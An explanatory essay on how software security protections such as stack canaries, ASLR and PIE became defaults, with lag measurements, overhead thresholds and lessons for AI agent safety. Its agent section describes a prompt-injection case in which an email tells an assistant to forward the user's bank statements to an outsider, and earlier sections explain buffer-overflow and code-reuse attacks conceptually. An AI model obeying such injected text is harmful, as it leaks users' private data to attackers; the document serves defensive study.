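# How security research prototypes become default protections, and what that record implies for AI agent safety

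## Prototypes, defaults and the two kinds of software in question

Security researchers design far more software protections than anyone ships, but the stack canary became standard. A canary is a value that a program places in memory beside an important address and checks later to see whether an attacker has overwritten that address. Cowan, Pu and colleagues presented it in *StackGuard* in 1998 as a change of fewer than 100 lines to an existing compiler, and at first it protected only programs recompiled with that change. Today the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, build nearly all of their software with a canary, according to Ubuntu's *Default compiler and linker flags*, so people who install Ubuntu get the protection without needing to know it exists.

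Most proposals never get that far. In *SoK*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues surveyed 30 years of defenses against the same family of attacks and found most of them unused. Payer (2018) counts hundreds of proposals in *CS527 Software Security Mitigations* and lists five that were deployed. The same problem now faces people who work on AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as an email account or a command line to carry out tasks. Researchers have built prototype protections for agents, but someone has to turn them into features that ordinary users have.

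### The steps from paper to default

A protection can pass through six states on the way from prototype to default, but it may skip some or stay in any of them permanently.

1. A paper describes the protection, and nobody outside the research group can run it.
2. A prototype is a working implementation that shows the idea to be feasible. Nobody has promised to maintain or support it.
3. A patch outside the product is code that others can apply themselves, while the project that owns the product has not accepted it. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, mentions one from the PaX project, which changed Linux so that a program could write to a piece of memory or execute it, but never both.
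4. An opt-in feature ships with the product and stays inactive until a user or developer turns it on.
5. A default protection is active in the product as shipped.
6. A default that nobody can switch off leaves the user no choice. The code-hosting site GitHub imposed a rule of this kind when it made many contributors use two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password; GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports the results.

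A protection can be in different states in different products, so "deployed" means little unless the product is specified. Coverage, the share of programs, devices or products in which a protection is active, is a separate matter.

### Why the default setting matters

*Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes an informal survey in which several hundred people sent in their Microsoft Word settings files. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the program's 150 or more settings. Autosave was off by default in that version because a programmer had filled the file with zeros as a placeholder, zero meant "off", and nobody ever supplied the intended values. Nearly all of the users therefore worked without autosave, and those interviewed assumed Microsoft had a reason for turning it off.

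That result is too strong to generalize. *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996) found that 92% of its participants had customized the software in some way, mostly to suit the way they worked. So people do change settings when the change helps with their work. A security setting seldom does, because it takes some effort now and helps only if an attack comes.

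Spool also found that programmers and designers were an exception, often changing more than 40% of the options. Judging by figures from GitHub, though, many developers do not look after their own security settings. GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reports that while two-factor authentication was voluntary, about 16.5% of active GitHub users had it on, as did 6.44% of users of npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. Once GitHub required it, nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement enrolled. The gap is very large, although the groups are not the same and a requirement is stronger than a default.

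Microsoft's experience is closer to a pure default. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) describes sign-in protections that the company switched on for new business customers from October 2019. More than 30 million organizations had them by 2022, and most left them on. These organizations suffered 80% less account compromise than Microsoft's customers overall, though this was not a controlled experiment and newer customers may differ in other ways. Older customers had stayed exposed unless they turned on protections themselves. Microsoft then extended the default to those who had never changed a security setting, which it expected to protect another 60 million accounts.

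### How a memory error becomes an attack

Much of the older record concerns programs in C and C++. These languages rely on the programmer to keep data inside the memory reserved for it, and programmers regularly fail to do so. The *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* (2025), from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, cites findings by Microsoft and by Google's Chrome team that memory errors account for about 70% of their security flaws. It also cites a rough estimate that rewriting all C and C++ code in safer languages would cost $2.4 trillion, so these bugs will be around for a long time. Exploit mitigations leave the bugs in place but make them harder to turn into attacks.

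In a small example from Payer, a function copies text into a 12-byte buffer without checking the text's length. The buffer has room for eleven characters plus the zero byte that marks the end of the text. If the text is longer, the copying continues into neighboring memory. The buffer is on the stack, where a program keeps the working data of its active functions. The stack also holds each function's return address, the place where the program continues when the function finishes. In Payer's version compiled without protection, the return address begins 24 bytes after the start of the buffer, so characters 25 to 32 of the text replace it. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to whatever address those characters encode.

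The attacker still needs useful code to jump to. In code injection, the input contains that code, usually a short sequence of machine instructions that opens a command shell, and the new return address points to it. Cowan and colleagues explain that the usual targets were programs with full administrator rights, so the attacker's shell had those rights too. The attacker doesn't have to aim exactly, because they can repeat the address several times and put a long row of do-nothing instructions before the code, so that a jump to any point in the row succeeds.

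Defenders responded by making data memory non-executable, which stops injected code from running. Attackers then turned to code reuse, pointing the return address at code already in the program, typically in the C standard library, which almost every Unix program loads. Shacham showed that this attack was as powerful as code injection, although defenders had thought it weaker because it seemed to allow only a sequence of calls to whole functions. An attacker can chain fragments of two or three instructions, each ending in a return. On x86 processors instructions vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one produces an instruction that no programmer wrote, much as the word "address" contains "dress". Shacham found thousands of usable fragments in one copy of the library, and a small selection was enough for arbitrary computation.

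A protection can reach every machine and still stop only the attack its designers had in mind. Szekeres and colleagues concluded in their survey that real attacks could defeat every protection then in use.

### Who controls which switch

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. The canary check is part of that machine code, so the compiler has to insert it, and OpenSSF warns that adding such protections to programs already in circulation can be impossible. Recompiling one program may not be enough either. Cowan and colleagues rebuilt umount, a utility that detaches disks, with canaries, but their attack on it still worked because the bug was in the shared C library, which they also had to rebuild.

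The kernel, the core of the operating system, loads programs, allocates memory and enforces the rules on which memory may run as code. Some protections need both the kernel and the compiler. With address space layout randomization (ASLR), the kernel loads code and data at unpredictable addresses, but it can move a program's main code only if the compiler has built that code to run from any address. The kernel is also a C program with its own long list of build options. In *Kconfig Language*, the manual for those options, the Linux project asks developers to leave new ones off by default, with rare exceptions, to keep the kernel from growing at each release, though anyone configuring a kernel can change these defaults.

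The upstream project owns the original code, and its maintainers decide what goes in and how it behaves by default. The upstream version of GCC, a compiler widely used on Linux, leaves security hardening off, for what OpenSSF calls historical reasons. Those who take the code, change it and distribute it are downstream. A Linux distribution such as Ubuntu or Fedora is downstream of thousands of projects. It collects a kernel, a compiler and a large archive of programs, then builds and ships them together.

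A distribution can therefore turn on protections that upstream leaves off by default. Ubuntu did this with the compiler option that lets a program's main code load at different memory addresses. The option slowed programs by 5–10% on processors with few registers (the small stores inside the processor), so Ubuntu first used it only for selected security-critical packages. It then turned the option on for 64-bit processors, which do not have the same slowdown, and later for everything. Ubuntu turns the canary off for a short list of programs that do not work well with it.

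Linux distributions set their compiler defaults separately. In *In Fedora22, GCC not enabled the -fstack-protector by default, why?*, Stone (2015) answered a developer who had compiled the same few lines on Ubuntu and Fedora. Ubuntu's compiler had added a stack canary and Fedora's had not. As far as Stone knew, Fedora had changed only one of GCC's upstream defaults, for debugging information. A distribution can still request canaries when it builds its own packages, so this result is little evidence about Fedora's own programs. The default does matter for people who compile their own software. Speakers at the open-source conference FOSDEM likewise said that whoever builds from source is responsible for enabling the protections.

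Companies that make routers and similar devices also build Linux for themselves, and *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (2022) found that their use of protections varied widely from vendor to vendor. AVM, a router maker, used canaries in most of its programs but rarely used Fortify Source, a compiler feature that adds checks to risky library calls. Programs for x86 processors had more protections than programs for MIPS, another processor family. Some gaps came from Linux itself rather than the device makers. Linux placed code on the stack to emulate certain arithmetic instructions, so the stack had to stay executable until a kernel patch arrived in 2016.

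### AI agents and prompt injection

"AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, treats an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. The language model at its center only produces output, such as a request to search a mailbox. The software around the model, known as the agent framework or, in the Forum's term, the harness, passes the user's request to the model, runs the tools that the model's output calls for, and adds each result to the text that the model processes next. The framework also controls access to those tools, which makes it a natural place for checks.

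Suppose a user asks an assistant to deal with overnight emails. The framework fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input, along with the request. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence telling the assistant to find the user's bank statements and forward them to an outside address. The model has no dependable way to separate that sentence from the user's instructions, since both reach it as text. If it follows the sentence, it requests a search of the mailbox and then an email with the statements attached. The framework carries out both requests because the user gave the assistant access to the mailbox and permission to send. This attack is called prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses almost the same case and calls resistance to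 such attacks an open problem.

Prompt injection resembles code injection fairly closely. Payer points out that processors once made no distinction between code and data, so an attacker's input could run as a program. The Forum traces prompt injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Processor makers addressed their problem with one bit per page of memory, which stops the processor from executing what is stored there. Developers can train a model to give less weight to outside text, but training does not enforce the separation as strictly as that bit does.

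Control over agents is divided too. The Forum assigns duties to the companies that develop models, those that deploy agents, the providers of frameworks and tools, the outside services that agents visit, and the users who grant access. A framework provider is rather like a compiler project or a distribution, because its default settings reach everyone who builds on the framework without changing them.

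### How far the comparison reaches

The history of canaries, address randomization and related protections can show someone who wants to make an agent protection standard what work lies between a prototype and a default, who did that work, and what they gave up to get it accepted. These things depend more on maintainers, overhead and habits than on the type of bug. The comparison should hold best for protections that are ordinary software outside the model, such as a limit on which files an agent can open. The Forum considers conventional, deterministic controls well suited to that layer. The comparison is weaker for model training and attack detectors, which lower an attacker's success rate but guarantee nothing in a particular case.

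The history of older software protections cannot show whether a given agent protection works. A canary checks only whether one value in memory has changed, but a check on an agent may have to establish whether the user wanted an email sent, and a user who said only "deal with my emails" has not made that clear. The history also does not provide a timetable to copy, because it consists of a few well-documented cases, with successes easier to trace than failures. Nearly all of these cases come from compilers, kernels and operating systems that already had established maintainers and release routines when the protection arrived.

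## Dating the path from paper to default

A lag is the time from the first public paper or code for a protection to a stated later milestone. "ASLR took four years" is too vague to check, because someone else could pick a different operating system and arrive at twenty. Two people will get the same number if they first agree on four things:

- The start event is the first public paper or the first public code, whichever came earlier.
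- The end event is a dated change in a product, such as the first stable release with the protection on. A test version or a commit (a recorded change to the source code) usually comes earlier and gives a shorter lag.
- The product is a named system, with its version and processor type where they matter.
- The coverage is the figure at the end event, since it may grow later. If the protection has several parts, it also matters which of them are on.

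The lag is the end date minus the start date. Months are precise enough, since older records often give no day.

### Redwine and Riddle's 17 years

Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published *Software Technology Maturation* in 1985, 13 years before StackGuard. They wanted to know how long a software technology takes to get from research into common use, and they collected case histories of ideas that mostly began in the 1960s and 1970s. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, a master's thesis about their study, describes fourteen cases and the six phases that the authors used to compare them:

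1. Basic research lasts until someone has a key idea or a clear statement of the problem.
2. In concept formulation, people discuss the idea informally and publish partial solutions, until a paper or demonstration presents a clear one.
3. Development and extension covers the first trials and ends when a usable version is available.
4. In internal enhancement and exploration, the developers apply the technology to real problems, stabilize it and write training material.
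5. External enhancement and exploration is the same work by a wider group, and ends with substantial evidence that the technology is valuable.
6. In popularization the technology reaches production quality and spreads, with milestones at 40% and 70% of the community.

Pfleeger (1999) reports in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* that the cases took 11 to 23 years, with an average of 17. Once a technology was developed, it took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. The 17-year average appears to include this later stage.

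It is unclear what these figures measure. Pfleeger counts the 23 years from concept formulation to the point where popularization could begin, but Locklear counts them from basic research to popularization. For an idea that spent a long time in basic research, the two counts start years apart.

The study's loose definition of "technology" is a bigger problem. Its cases include an operating system (Unix), a way of writing code (structured programming), a whole research field (formal verification) and a rule about acquiring and developing software (US Air Force Regulation 800-14). Pfleeger objects that this mixes the specific with the general. A product has a release date, but a field has no obvious beginning, and people adopt a regulation because they are ordered to. Redwine and Riddle observed that broad fields took longer because their parts had to mature first. The 17-year average therefore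 depends on how many fields, products and rules they chose. None of these cases is much like a stack canary, which began as a small change to one compiler.

Popularization is also different from becoming a default. Redwine and Riddle tracked technologies that a community of professionals had to take up, while a default can reach most users of a product in one release. According to Locklear, they warned that they had too few cases to establish a typical time, and thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's schedule from the schedules of others.

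### One idea in four operating systems

ASLR is a better case for practice because it is a single idea with a fairly clear start. The main developer of PaX coined the term in July 2001, according to *ASLR*, a history on isopenbsdsecu.re, a website that examines the security claims of the OpenBSD operating system. PaX's first code for randomizing programs and libraries followed in August, so the start date is July 2001, give or take a month.

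It is less clear what counts as ASLR, because two systems can both have it and differ a great deal in what it protects and how well. The PaX design document divides a program's memory into three groups and randomizes each one separately. The first holds the main program and its heap (memory that the program requests while running), the second mainly holds shared libraries, and the third is the stack. The strength of the protection also depends on the number of random bits in each group. If an attacker has to guess N bits and the layout changes after every attempt, the chance of success within x attempts is 1 − (1 − 2^−N)^x. PaX gave libraries 16 random bits on 32-bit x86 processors, so an attacker has a 2% chance of success within about a thousand guesses and a 98% chance within about 260,000.

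Measured from July 2001 to the first stable release with ASLR on by default, the lags are as follows:

- **OpenBSD 3.4: 2 years and 4 months.** OpenBSD (2003) announced this version on November 1, 2003. Only 32-bit x86 machines got random addresses for libraries and program code, and on the release's web page OpenBSD called the library addresses "somewhat randomized".
- **Linux 2.6.12: 3 years and 11 months.** The news item *2.6.12 kernel released* (2005), which drew its first reader comment on June 18, lists address randomization among the new features. The commit that turned it on dates from March 5. This version was weaker than PaX's, and kernel developers argued over it that year.
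- **Windows Vista: 5 years and 4 months, or 5 years and 6 months.** Microsoft finished Vista in November 2006 and put it on general sale in January 2007. As Microsoft's *Windows Vista Address Space Layout Randomization* explains, the default covered stacks, heaps and the programs and libraries that came with Windows. Programs from other companies had to opt in.
- **FreeBSD 13.2: 21 years and 9 months.** FreeBSD (2023) announced this version of its free Unix-like system on April 11, 2023, with ASLR on for 64-bit programs.

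The lag depends on which event marks the end. OpenBSD's developers added a random offset to the stack in August 2001 and turned it on by default in February 2002. Counting to that default gives a lag of seven months, but the offset covered only one of the three groups, and the developer who wrote the code said it "doesn't really give any real security".

In May 2006, Naraine (2006) reported in *Microsoft Finds (Random) Way to Secure Vista* that ASLR was on by default in Vista's second beta. Counting to that beta would shorten the lag to 4 years and 10 months, but Microsoft (2006) still described the feature as work in progress at the time, so the beta is a poor end date for measuring when ordinary users got the protection.

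FreeBSD has three possible dates for turning on ASLR by default. Its developers enabled it in their main development branch on November 16, 2021, according to FreeBSD's *HEADS-UP* (2021). Dulęba copied the change to the version 13 branch on July 19, 2022 (*Enable ASLR by default for 64-bit executables*, 2022), and users of stable releases got it in April 2023. FreeBSD's developers had already added ASLR support while working on version 13 but left it off, according to the FreeBSD Wiki's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*. They excluded 32-bit programs from the default because random gaps break up the small address space, which can cause failures in tasks that need a lot of memory, such as compiling the whole system.

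Some Linux users may get a protection before it reaches the upstream kernel. In comments on the news of Linux 2.6.12, a reader with Fedora Core 3 asked why addresses on his machine already changed at every run, and another replied that Red Hat's kernels had long contained variants of the feature. Two forum comments are weak evidence, but anyone dating a Linux default should check the large distributions as well as the upstream kernel.

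All four lags are measured from the same start date, so they range from 28 to 261 months only because the products made ASLR a default at different times. A single figure for how long ASLR took would obscure the differences between products.

### Seven protections compared

The table below applies the same method to seven protections, including the now familiar canaries, ASLR and non-executable memory. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks at run time that a program jumps only to destinations its source code allows. Kernel page-table isolation keeps most of the kernel's memory out of the address map the processor uses while an ordinary program runs. Memory tagging gives matching labels to a piece of memory and the pointers to it, so the processor can detect an access with the wrong label. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

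"Mainstream" here means Windows, Linux, the Apple and Android systems, and the major browsers. "By" gives the latest possible date, since a small distribution may have been first without leaving a good record. According to isopenbsdsecu.re, OpenBSD's claim to have been the first widely used system with ASLR on by default is doubtful, because two security-focused Linux distributions may have had as many users.

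Secondary lists help find dates but have gaps. *OpenBSD security features*, a reference article, dates OpenBSD's first default canaries to version 3.3. NCC Group's *Exploitation Mitigations* (2023), a security company's list of protections by product and version, covers non-executable memory in Linux and CFI in Chrome and Android. It lists the version as "unknown" for canaries in Android and has a question mark for ASLR in FreeBSD, although FreeBSD's own records give the exact day of that change.

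| Protection | First publication | First default anywhere | First mainstream default | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | January 1998, StackGuard | By 2003, OpenBSD 3.3 | By 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 | Default on mainstream systems; uneven on routers and similar devices |
| ASLR | July 2001, PaX | By February 2002, OpenBSD (stack only) | By June 2005, Linux 2.6.12 | Default on mainstream systems, though strength and coverage vary |
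| Non-executable memory | By July 1998, a Linux patch for the stack | By 2003, OpenBSD | By 2004, Linux 2.6.8 | Default on mainstream systems |
| CFI | 2005, a research paper | By 2015, Windows 10 | By 2015, Windows 10 | Partial: parts of Windows and Android, and Chrome |
| Kernel page-table isolation | 2017, the KAISER prototype | By January 2018, Linux, Windows and macOS | By January 2018, the same systems | Default where the processor needs it |
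| Memory tagging | 2018 for Arm's design; the idea is older | By 2023, GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android | 2025, iPhone 17 | Default on recent iPhones; many devices lack the hardware |
| seL4 | 2009, the proof | In specialized products only | None | Niche |

From first publication to first mainstream default, page-table isolation took about a year at most and ASLR about four years. Non-executable memory took about six years, canaries and memory tagging about seven, and CFI about ten. Page-table isolation became a default so quickly because it blocked Meltdown, a serious processor flaw that became public in January 2018.

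### Missing and unfinished cases

The first of two biases in any table of this kind is survivorship bias, because ideas that never shipped are missing. Payer counted hundreds of proposals and five deployments, which implies hundreds of missing rows, yet six of the seven ideas listed here became mainstream defaults. The table can suggest how long a successful protection takes to become a default, but not how likely a prototype is to succeed. Expecting a new prototype to become a default in seven years assumes that it will be one of the few that do.

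The second bias comes from unfinished cases. They have no end date, so they are easy to leave out of an average, and the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished. In July 2020, an analyst who counted Vista's general sale as the end date for Windows would have found an average ASLR lag of 3 years and 11 months across OpenBSD, Linux and Windows. FreeBSD had already gone 19 years without the default, so the analyst could have predicted that including it would raise the average. Less than three years later, FreeBSD 13.2 enabled ASLR by default, and the average of the four rose to about 8 years and 4 months.

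The remedy is to enter such a case as "at least 19 years" and to use the median, which doesn't depend on exactly how long the slowest case takes. The median of the four systems was about 4 years and 8 months in 2020, with FreeBSD counted as unfinished, and is the same today. In the larger table, seL4 belongs in the calculation as "at least 17 years", even though it may never become a mainstream default.

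Redwine and Riddle's figures probably have the same bias. According to Locklear, only six of the fourteen technologies had reached popularization by 1985. Formal verification, the field that later produced seL4, was one of the eight that had not. If the 17-year average comes only from finished cases, it is too low for the whole group.

### The valley of death

Dates show how long the path took, but they don't explain why so many prototypes stop early. In *Crossing the “Valley of Death”*, Maughan, Balenson and colleagues (2013) discuss the gap between a finished research project and a usable product. They think most researchers want their work to have an effect but face conditions that make this difficult. Universities reward publications, and few people are good at both research and business. Project money often runs out before anyone has paid to turn the prototype into a product, and the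 researchers move on to another problem.

The authors' remedy is to plan for that work from the beginning. They want funders to make it a requirement in every part of a program, to start it when the program starts, to keep future users involved throughout, and to pay for it. Their model is a cycle with four stages:

1. The funder collects prioritized needs from customers and from the operators of critical infrastructure.
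2. It turns these needs into a research agenda and a call for proposals. Applicants have to state how mature their technology is and how it will reach users. A mature technology may need money only for a demonstration, a prototype also needs development, and a new idea needs applied research first.
3. During the research, customers see demonstrations and give feedback, and the researchers test their work on shared facilities with realistic data.
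4. Afterwards come independent assessments, pilots with real users, and a search for investors, buyers or open-source partners.

IronKey, a maker of secure USB memory sticks, went through most of this with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. The department paid for independent tests, which led to improvements, and ran a pilot among its own staff. Its research branch then bought the devices as standard issue. IronKey also raised more than $20 million in venture funding and grew from two founders to over 100 employees before a storage company acquired it in 2011.

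The evidence for the model is thin. Maughan ran the department's cybersecurity research, and his co-authors worked at SRI International, a research institute that had a contract with the department and trained its researchers in this approach. They list 13 successes without saying how many projects the program funded. They tell researchers that success often takes many failed attempts but describe none of the failures.

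The 13 entries also end before the technology becomes a default. Most record a sale, a pilot, an acquisition or a product on the market, after which each customer still decides whether to use the technology. The closest to a default is a set of anti-phishing techniques from Stanford University, which most browsers had adopted in some form. For that kind of protection, the maintainers of the browser, compiler or kernel are the people to involve early.

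## Passing the cost and compatibility tests

Compiler and operating system maintainers have to deal with anything a new protection slows down or breaks. In their 2013 survey, Szekeres and colleagues examined why so few defenses against memory errors had come into use and set out what a protection needs for a chance at wide adoption.

### Seven requirements

1. The policy, meaning the rule that the protection enforces, has to stop attacks that matter. Compaq's C compiler had an option to check array bounds, but it ignored pointers, and C turns an array into a pointer whenever a program passes it to a function. In a 2003 paper on adding canaries to GCC, Cowan and colleagues judged the option's security value to be low.
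2. False alarms have to be extremely rare, because nobody will run a protection that crashes working programs.
3. Programs must not run much slower. Szekeres and colleagues rank speed as the most important requirement after security itself.
4. Memory use should not grow too much. Some protections double it, though for most applications this matters less than speed.
5. Existing source code should work without changes. Even a small manual edit becomes too expensive when someone has to repeat it across thousands of programs.
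6. A protected program should still work with libraries that nobody has recompiled. Those libraries stay exposed, but people can adopt the protection a piece at a time.
7. The compiler should be able to protect each module separately, because programs load shared libraries that other people built. Some protections first analyze a whole program to work out which data each pointer may reach, which is difficult when the libraries can change later.

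### Where the 10% and 5% figures come from

Szekeres and colleagues found that techniques with more than roughly 10% overhead tend not to be widely adopted. They also reported a stricter view, that industry wants average overhead below 5%, and cited the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize, a contest for new protections against memory attacks.

Both figures are observations about past cases, not laws. The survey's comparison is too sparse to locate a limit, as this selection from it shows. The percentages are slowdowns on SPEC, a standard set of processor-heavy test programs.

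| Technique | Average overhead | Worst case | Compatibility problem | In use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Programs that generate code as they run | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | None | Yes |
| Shadow stack (a second copy of each return address) | 5% | 12% | Error handling that skips normal returns | No |
| Write Integrity Testing (limits which data each instruction can overwrite) | 10% | 25% | Unmodified libraries, separate modules | No |
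| The original CFI | 16% | 45% | Unmodified libraries, separate modules | No |
| Baggy Bounds Checking (checks that pointers stay inside their objects) | 60% | 127% | None | No |

Every technique in use had an average overhead of about zero, and the lowest overhead among unused techniques was 5%, so the data would fit a limit on overhead of 1% as well as one of 5%. The numbers are also rough because each tool's developers took their own measurements, using different machines and sometimes different programs.

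Compatibility was also an obstacle. Szekeres and colleagues considered the overhead of Write Integrity Testing and CFI fairly low, and blamed the failure of both on problems with libraries and modules. Baggy Bounds Checking was compatible with existing software but far too slow.

### Four protections that failed

Full bounds checking would stop overflows before they did any damage. Richard Jones and Paul Kelly added it to GCC in the 1990s. Each time a compiled program used a pointer, it looked up the start and size of the pointer's object. Pointers kept their normal size, but programs ran 10 to 30 times slower, according to Cowan and colleagues. Szekeres and colleagues put the slowdown at 11 to 12 times, an overhead of at least 1,000%.

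Fat pointers avoid the lookup by storing the bounds in the pointer itself, but programs still ran about five times slower. The pointers also no longer fitted in one machine word, so they were incompatible with code that expected the normal size. Cowan and colleagues thought further work could greatly reduce the slowdown, but probably not to a few percent.

SoftBound moved the bounds into a separate table, so that pointers kept their usual format. Its designers proved that it catches every out-of-bounds access if every module has the protection. If an unprotected library changes a pointer, the table goes out of date and the program may raise a false alarm. SoftBound's average overhead was 67%, much lower than that of earlier bounds checkers but still more than six times the 10% figure. It also missed attacks that use memory after the program has released it, and an extension that caught them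 raised the average overhead to 116%.

PointGuard, another of Cowan's projects, failed for a different reason. It encrypted pointers in memory and decrypted them just before use, so an attacker who overwrote one could not easily control where it pointed. All pointers shared one key, which an attacker could recover by seeing the encrypted form of a single pointer whose value they knew. Szekeres and colleagues think this weakness contributed less to PointGuard's failure than its incompatibility with both existing source code and existing binaries.

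### How the choice of benchmark changes the result

A canary adds work only when a program calls a function and returns from it, so its overhead depends on how often the program calls functions. StackGuard's designers measured this overhead in 1998 with a loop that added one to a number 500 million times. The loop took 15.1 seconds with no function calls, 35.1 when a tiny function did the adding, and 60.2 when that function had a canary. The calls alone therefore took 20 seconds without the canary and about 45 with it, an increase of 125%.

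The estimated overhead for a whole program is that increase multiplied by the share of running time the program spends on calls. If a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 4 of them on calls, the canary turns those 4 seconds into 9, so the program takes 105 seconds and the overhead is 5%. If calls take 40 of the 100 seconds, the canary turns those 40 seconds into 90 and the overhead is 50%.

The slowdown varied in the same way among real programs. In the 1998 tests, the GCC compiler took 7% longer with canaries, while ctags, a small tool that indexes source code, took 42% longer on a large set of files. The choice of test program can therefore determine whether the same protection falls above or below the 10% line.

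Cowan and colleagues, who developed StackGuard, later accused a rival team of choosing a test that favored its own tool. That tool, Libsafe from Bell Labs, replaces risky text-copying functions in the C library with versions that check the length. The Bell Labs team rated Libsafe's overhead as very low and StackGuard's as medium, partly based on tests with quicksort, a sorting program. Cowan and colleagues objected that quicksort stresses function calls, which StackGuard slows down, and leaves out the text functions that Libsafe slows down. The objection is fair for quicksort, but the comparison also included a mail server, an archiving tool and an image viewer, and StackGuard slowed all four programs by less than 15%.

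Cowan and colleagues preferred tests with a web server and a remote-login program, in which StackGuard's overhead was too small to measure. These results came from an earlier version of StackGuard because tests of the new one were unfinished. Tests with such programs also tend to understate a protection's overhead, because the programs spend much of their time in the kernel or waiting for the network. Szekeres and colleagues recommend including programs that keep the processor busy, especially client software such as browsers, which attackers mainly target.

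### How position-independent executables became affordable

ASLR can move a program's main code only if the program is a position-independent executable (PIE). For years most Linux distributions compiled only a few programs as PIEs, so the main code of the rest stayed at a fixed, predictable address. Ubuntu 11.10 had just 27 PIEs, according to Payer's *Too much PIE is bad for performance* (2012).

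Payer ran 19 SPEC programs on a 32-bit x86 system and found that PIE slowed them by 10% on average. The slowdown ranged from less than 1% to 26%, and seven programs slowed by more than 10%. The cause was a shortage of registers. These processors have eight, of which a program can use six or seven for its own values, and PIE took one of those. 64-bit x86 processors have twice as many registers, and PIE doesn't need to reserve one because the processor can locate data relative to the current instruction. In a quick test on 64-bit x86, the average slowdown was 3.6%.

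Compiler developers then reduced the overhead further. A PIE program often needed two memory reads to reach a global variable, which slowed Google's benchmarks by 1–5%, according to GCC (2014). The GCC 5 compiler assumes that the variable is in the main program. If it is in a shared library, the linker, which joins the compiled pieces, arranges for a copy in the main program. Fedora's *Harden All Packages* (2015) describes the remaining overhead on 64-bit x86 as "literally zero for many programs". Another change in GCC 5 can significantly reduce the overhead on 32-bit x86, according to Debian's *hardening-no-pie*.

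The major distributions made PIE the default within about two years of each other:

- Fedora did so in version 23, in 2015.
- Ubuntu switched 64-bit x86 and two other processor types in version 16.10, in October 2016, and all the rest in version 17.10 a year later.
- Debian changed its compiler in October 2016, and Debian's *release notes* list the new default for version 9, which came out in June 2017.
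- Gentoo followed in May 2017 for 64-bit x86, as Maier (2017) announced in *GCC 6 defaults to USE="pie ssp*.

The lag from PaX's first ASLR code in 2001 to Fedora 23 was about 14 years. Performance explains only part of it, because the slowdown on 64-bit systems was already below 5% in 2012. In February 2014, a developer wrote that Ubuntu and Debian left PIE off by default, even on 64-bit x86, because it slowed programs on 32-bit x86, and argued that 64-bit x86 should probably have it on anyway (codeblog, 2014).

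Fedora's developers argued about the overhead of position-independent executables (PIE) on 64-bit systems in January 2015. Jelinek (2015), in *F22 System Wide Change*, reported that GCC needed 2.1% more processor time for a large build when its C++ compiler was a PIE. Each copy of that compiler also had to modify more than a megabyte of memory at startup, instead of 24 kilobytes. In a reply, Trmač (2015) said GCC was probably the first significant example of an affected program. He said other programs were not limited by processor speed, already had to be PIE because they faced the network or ran with full privileges, or did their heavy work in shared libraries. He thought the protection was well worth it if longer build times were the only drawback.

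Fedora's steering committee still rejected the change for version 22, by seven votes to none, but approved it for version 23. The committee's ticket, *F23 System Wide Change* (jreznik, 2015), shows that the immediate problem was labor. One participant estimated that rebuilding every package as PIE would take perhaps three days of computing, but maintainers would then have to fix whatever failed to build.

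Fedora bundled PIE with a setting that makes a program find all its library functions at startup, instead of finding each one when it is first needed. In the same ticket, a developer complained that building one package now took about three and a half minutes instead of two and a half. Nearly all of that time was spent running a configuration script, which starts many short commands, and each command repeated the startup work. A benchmark of long-running programs would not have shown this slowdown.

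The new default also caused compatibility problems. Ubuntu's kernel stopped building on 64-bit x86, so Beattie (2016) wrote a patch, *disable -pie when gcc has it enabled by default*, to turn PIE off for that build. In *dmd not working on Ubuntu 16.10 because of default PIE linking*, hsteoh (2016) reported that a compiler for the D language could no longer produce programs because its prebuilt library was not position-independent. In *Builds on Stretch with new gcc-6 default fPIE* (Xen-users, 2016), a Debian user trying to build Xen, which runs virtual machines, asked whether all 187 of its build files would need patches.

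Debian had expected some of this. Its *Enabling PIE by default for Stretch* (2016) gave people about a week to raise major concerns, offered to leave out any processor type with a serious problem, and let individual packages turn PIE off. No one raised a major concern, so the release team asked for the default on 32-bit x86 as well.

Ubuntu's decision is a reason not to treat 10% as a fixed limit. In May 2016 Beattie wrote that Ubuntu had no plan to enable PIE on 32-bit x86. By October 2017 Ubuntu had enabled it, on the grounds that the security benefit was large enough. The 5–10% penalty in Ubuntu's documentation may predate the compiler improvements, but its developers evidently did not consider that penalty a reason to leave PIE off.

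Developers are now trying to extend the technique to the Linux kernel. An earlier attempt came with a warning that kernel-heavy work could run up to 10% slower. A newer patch, quoted in a reply by hpa (2026), makes the code 0.2–0.5% larger. Its developer found no slowdown on several types of processor, but used only one benchmark.

### A checklist for a proposed protection

1. Which current attacks does it stop, and what could an attacker who knows about it still do?
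2. How often does it block or crash legitimate work?
3. What are the average and worst-case overheads? An average under 5% meets both of the figures from the survey, but Payer lists terrible worst cases among the things that get a protection ignored.
4. Who chose the benchmark, and does it exercise the operations that the protection slows down? For an AI agent, does it also count tasks that the agent can no longer complete?
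5. How much does it add to memory use and startup time?
6. Do developers have to change their source code?
7. Does it work with components that nobody has rebuilt, and can each module adopt it separately?
8. Can a maintainer turn it off for one program without losing it everywhere else?
9. Who will fix what breaks when it becomes the default?
10. Does the cost come from a particular processor or compiler version? If so, measure it again on current ones before rejecting the protection.

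## Finding someone to maintain it: the stack canary

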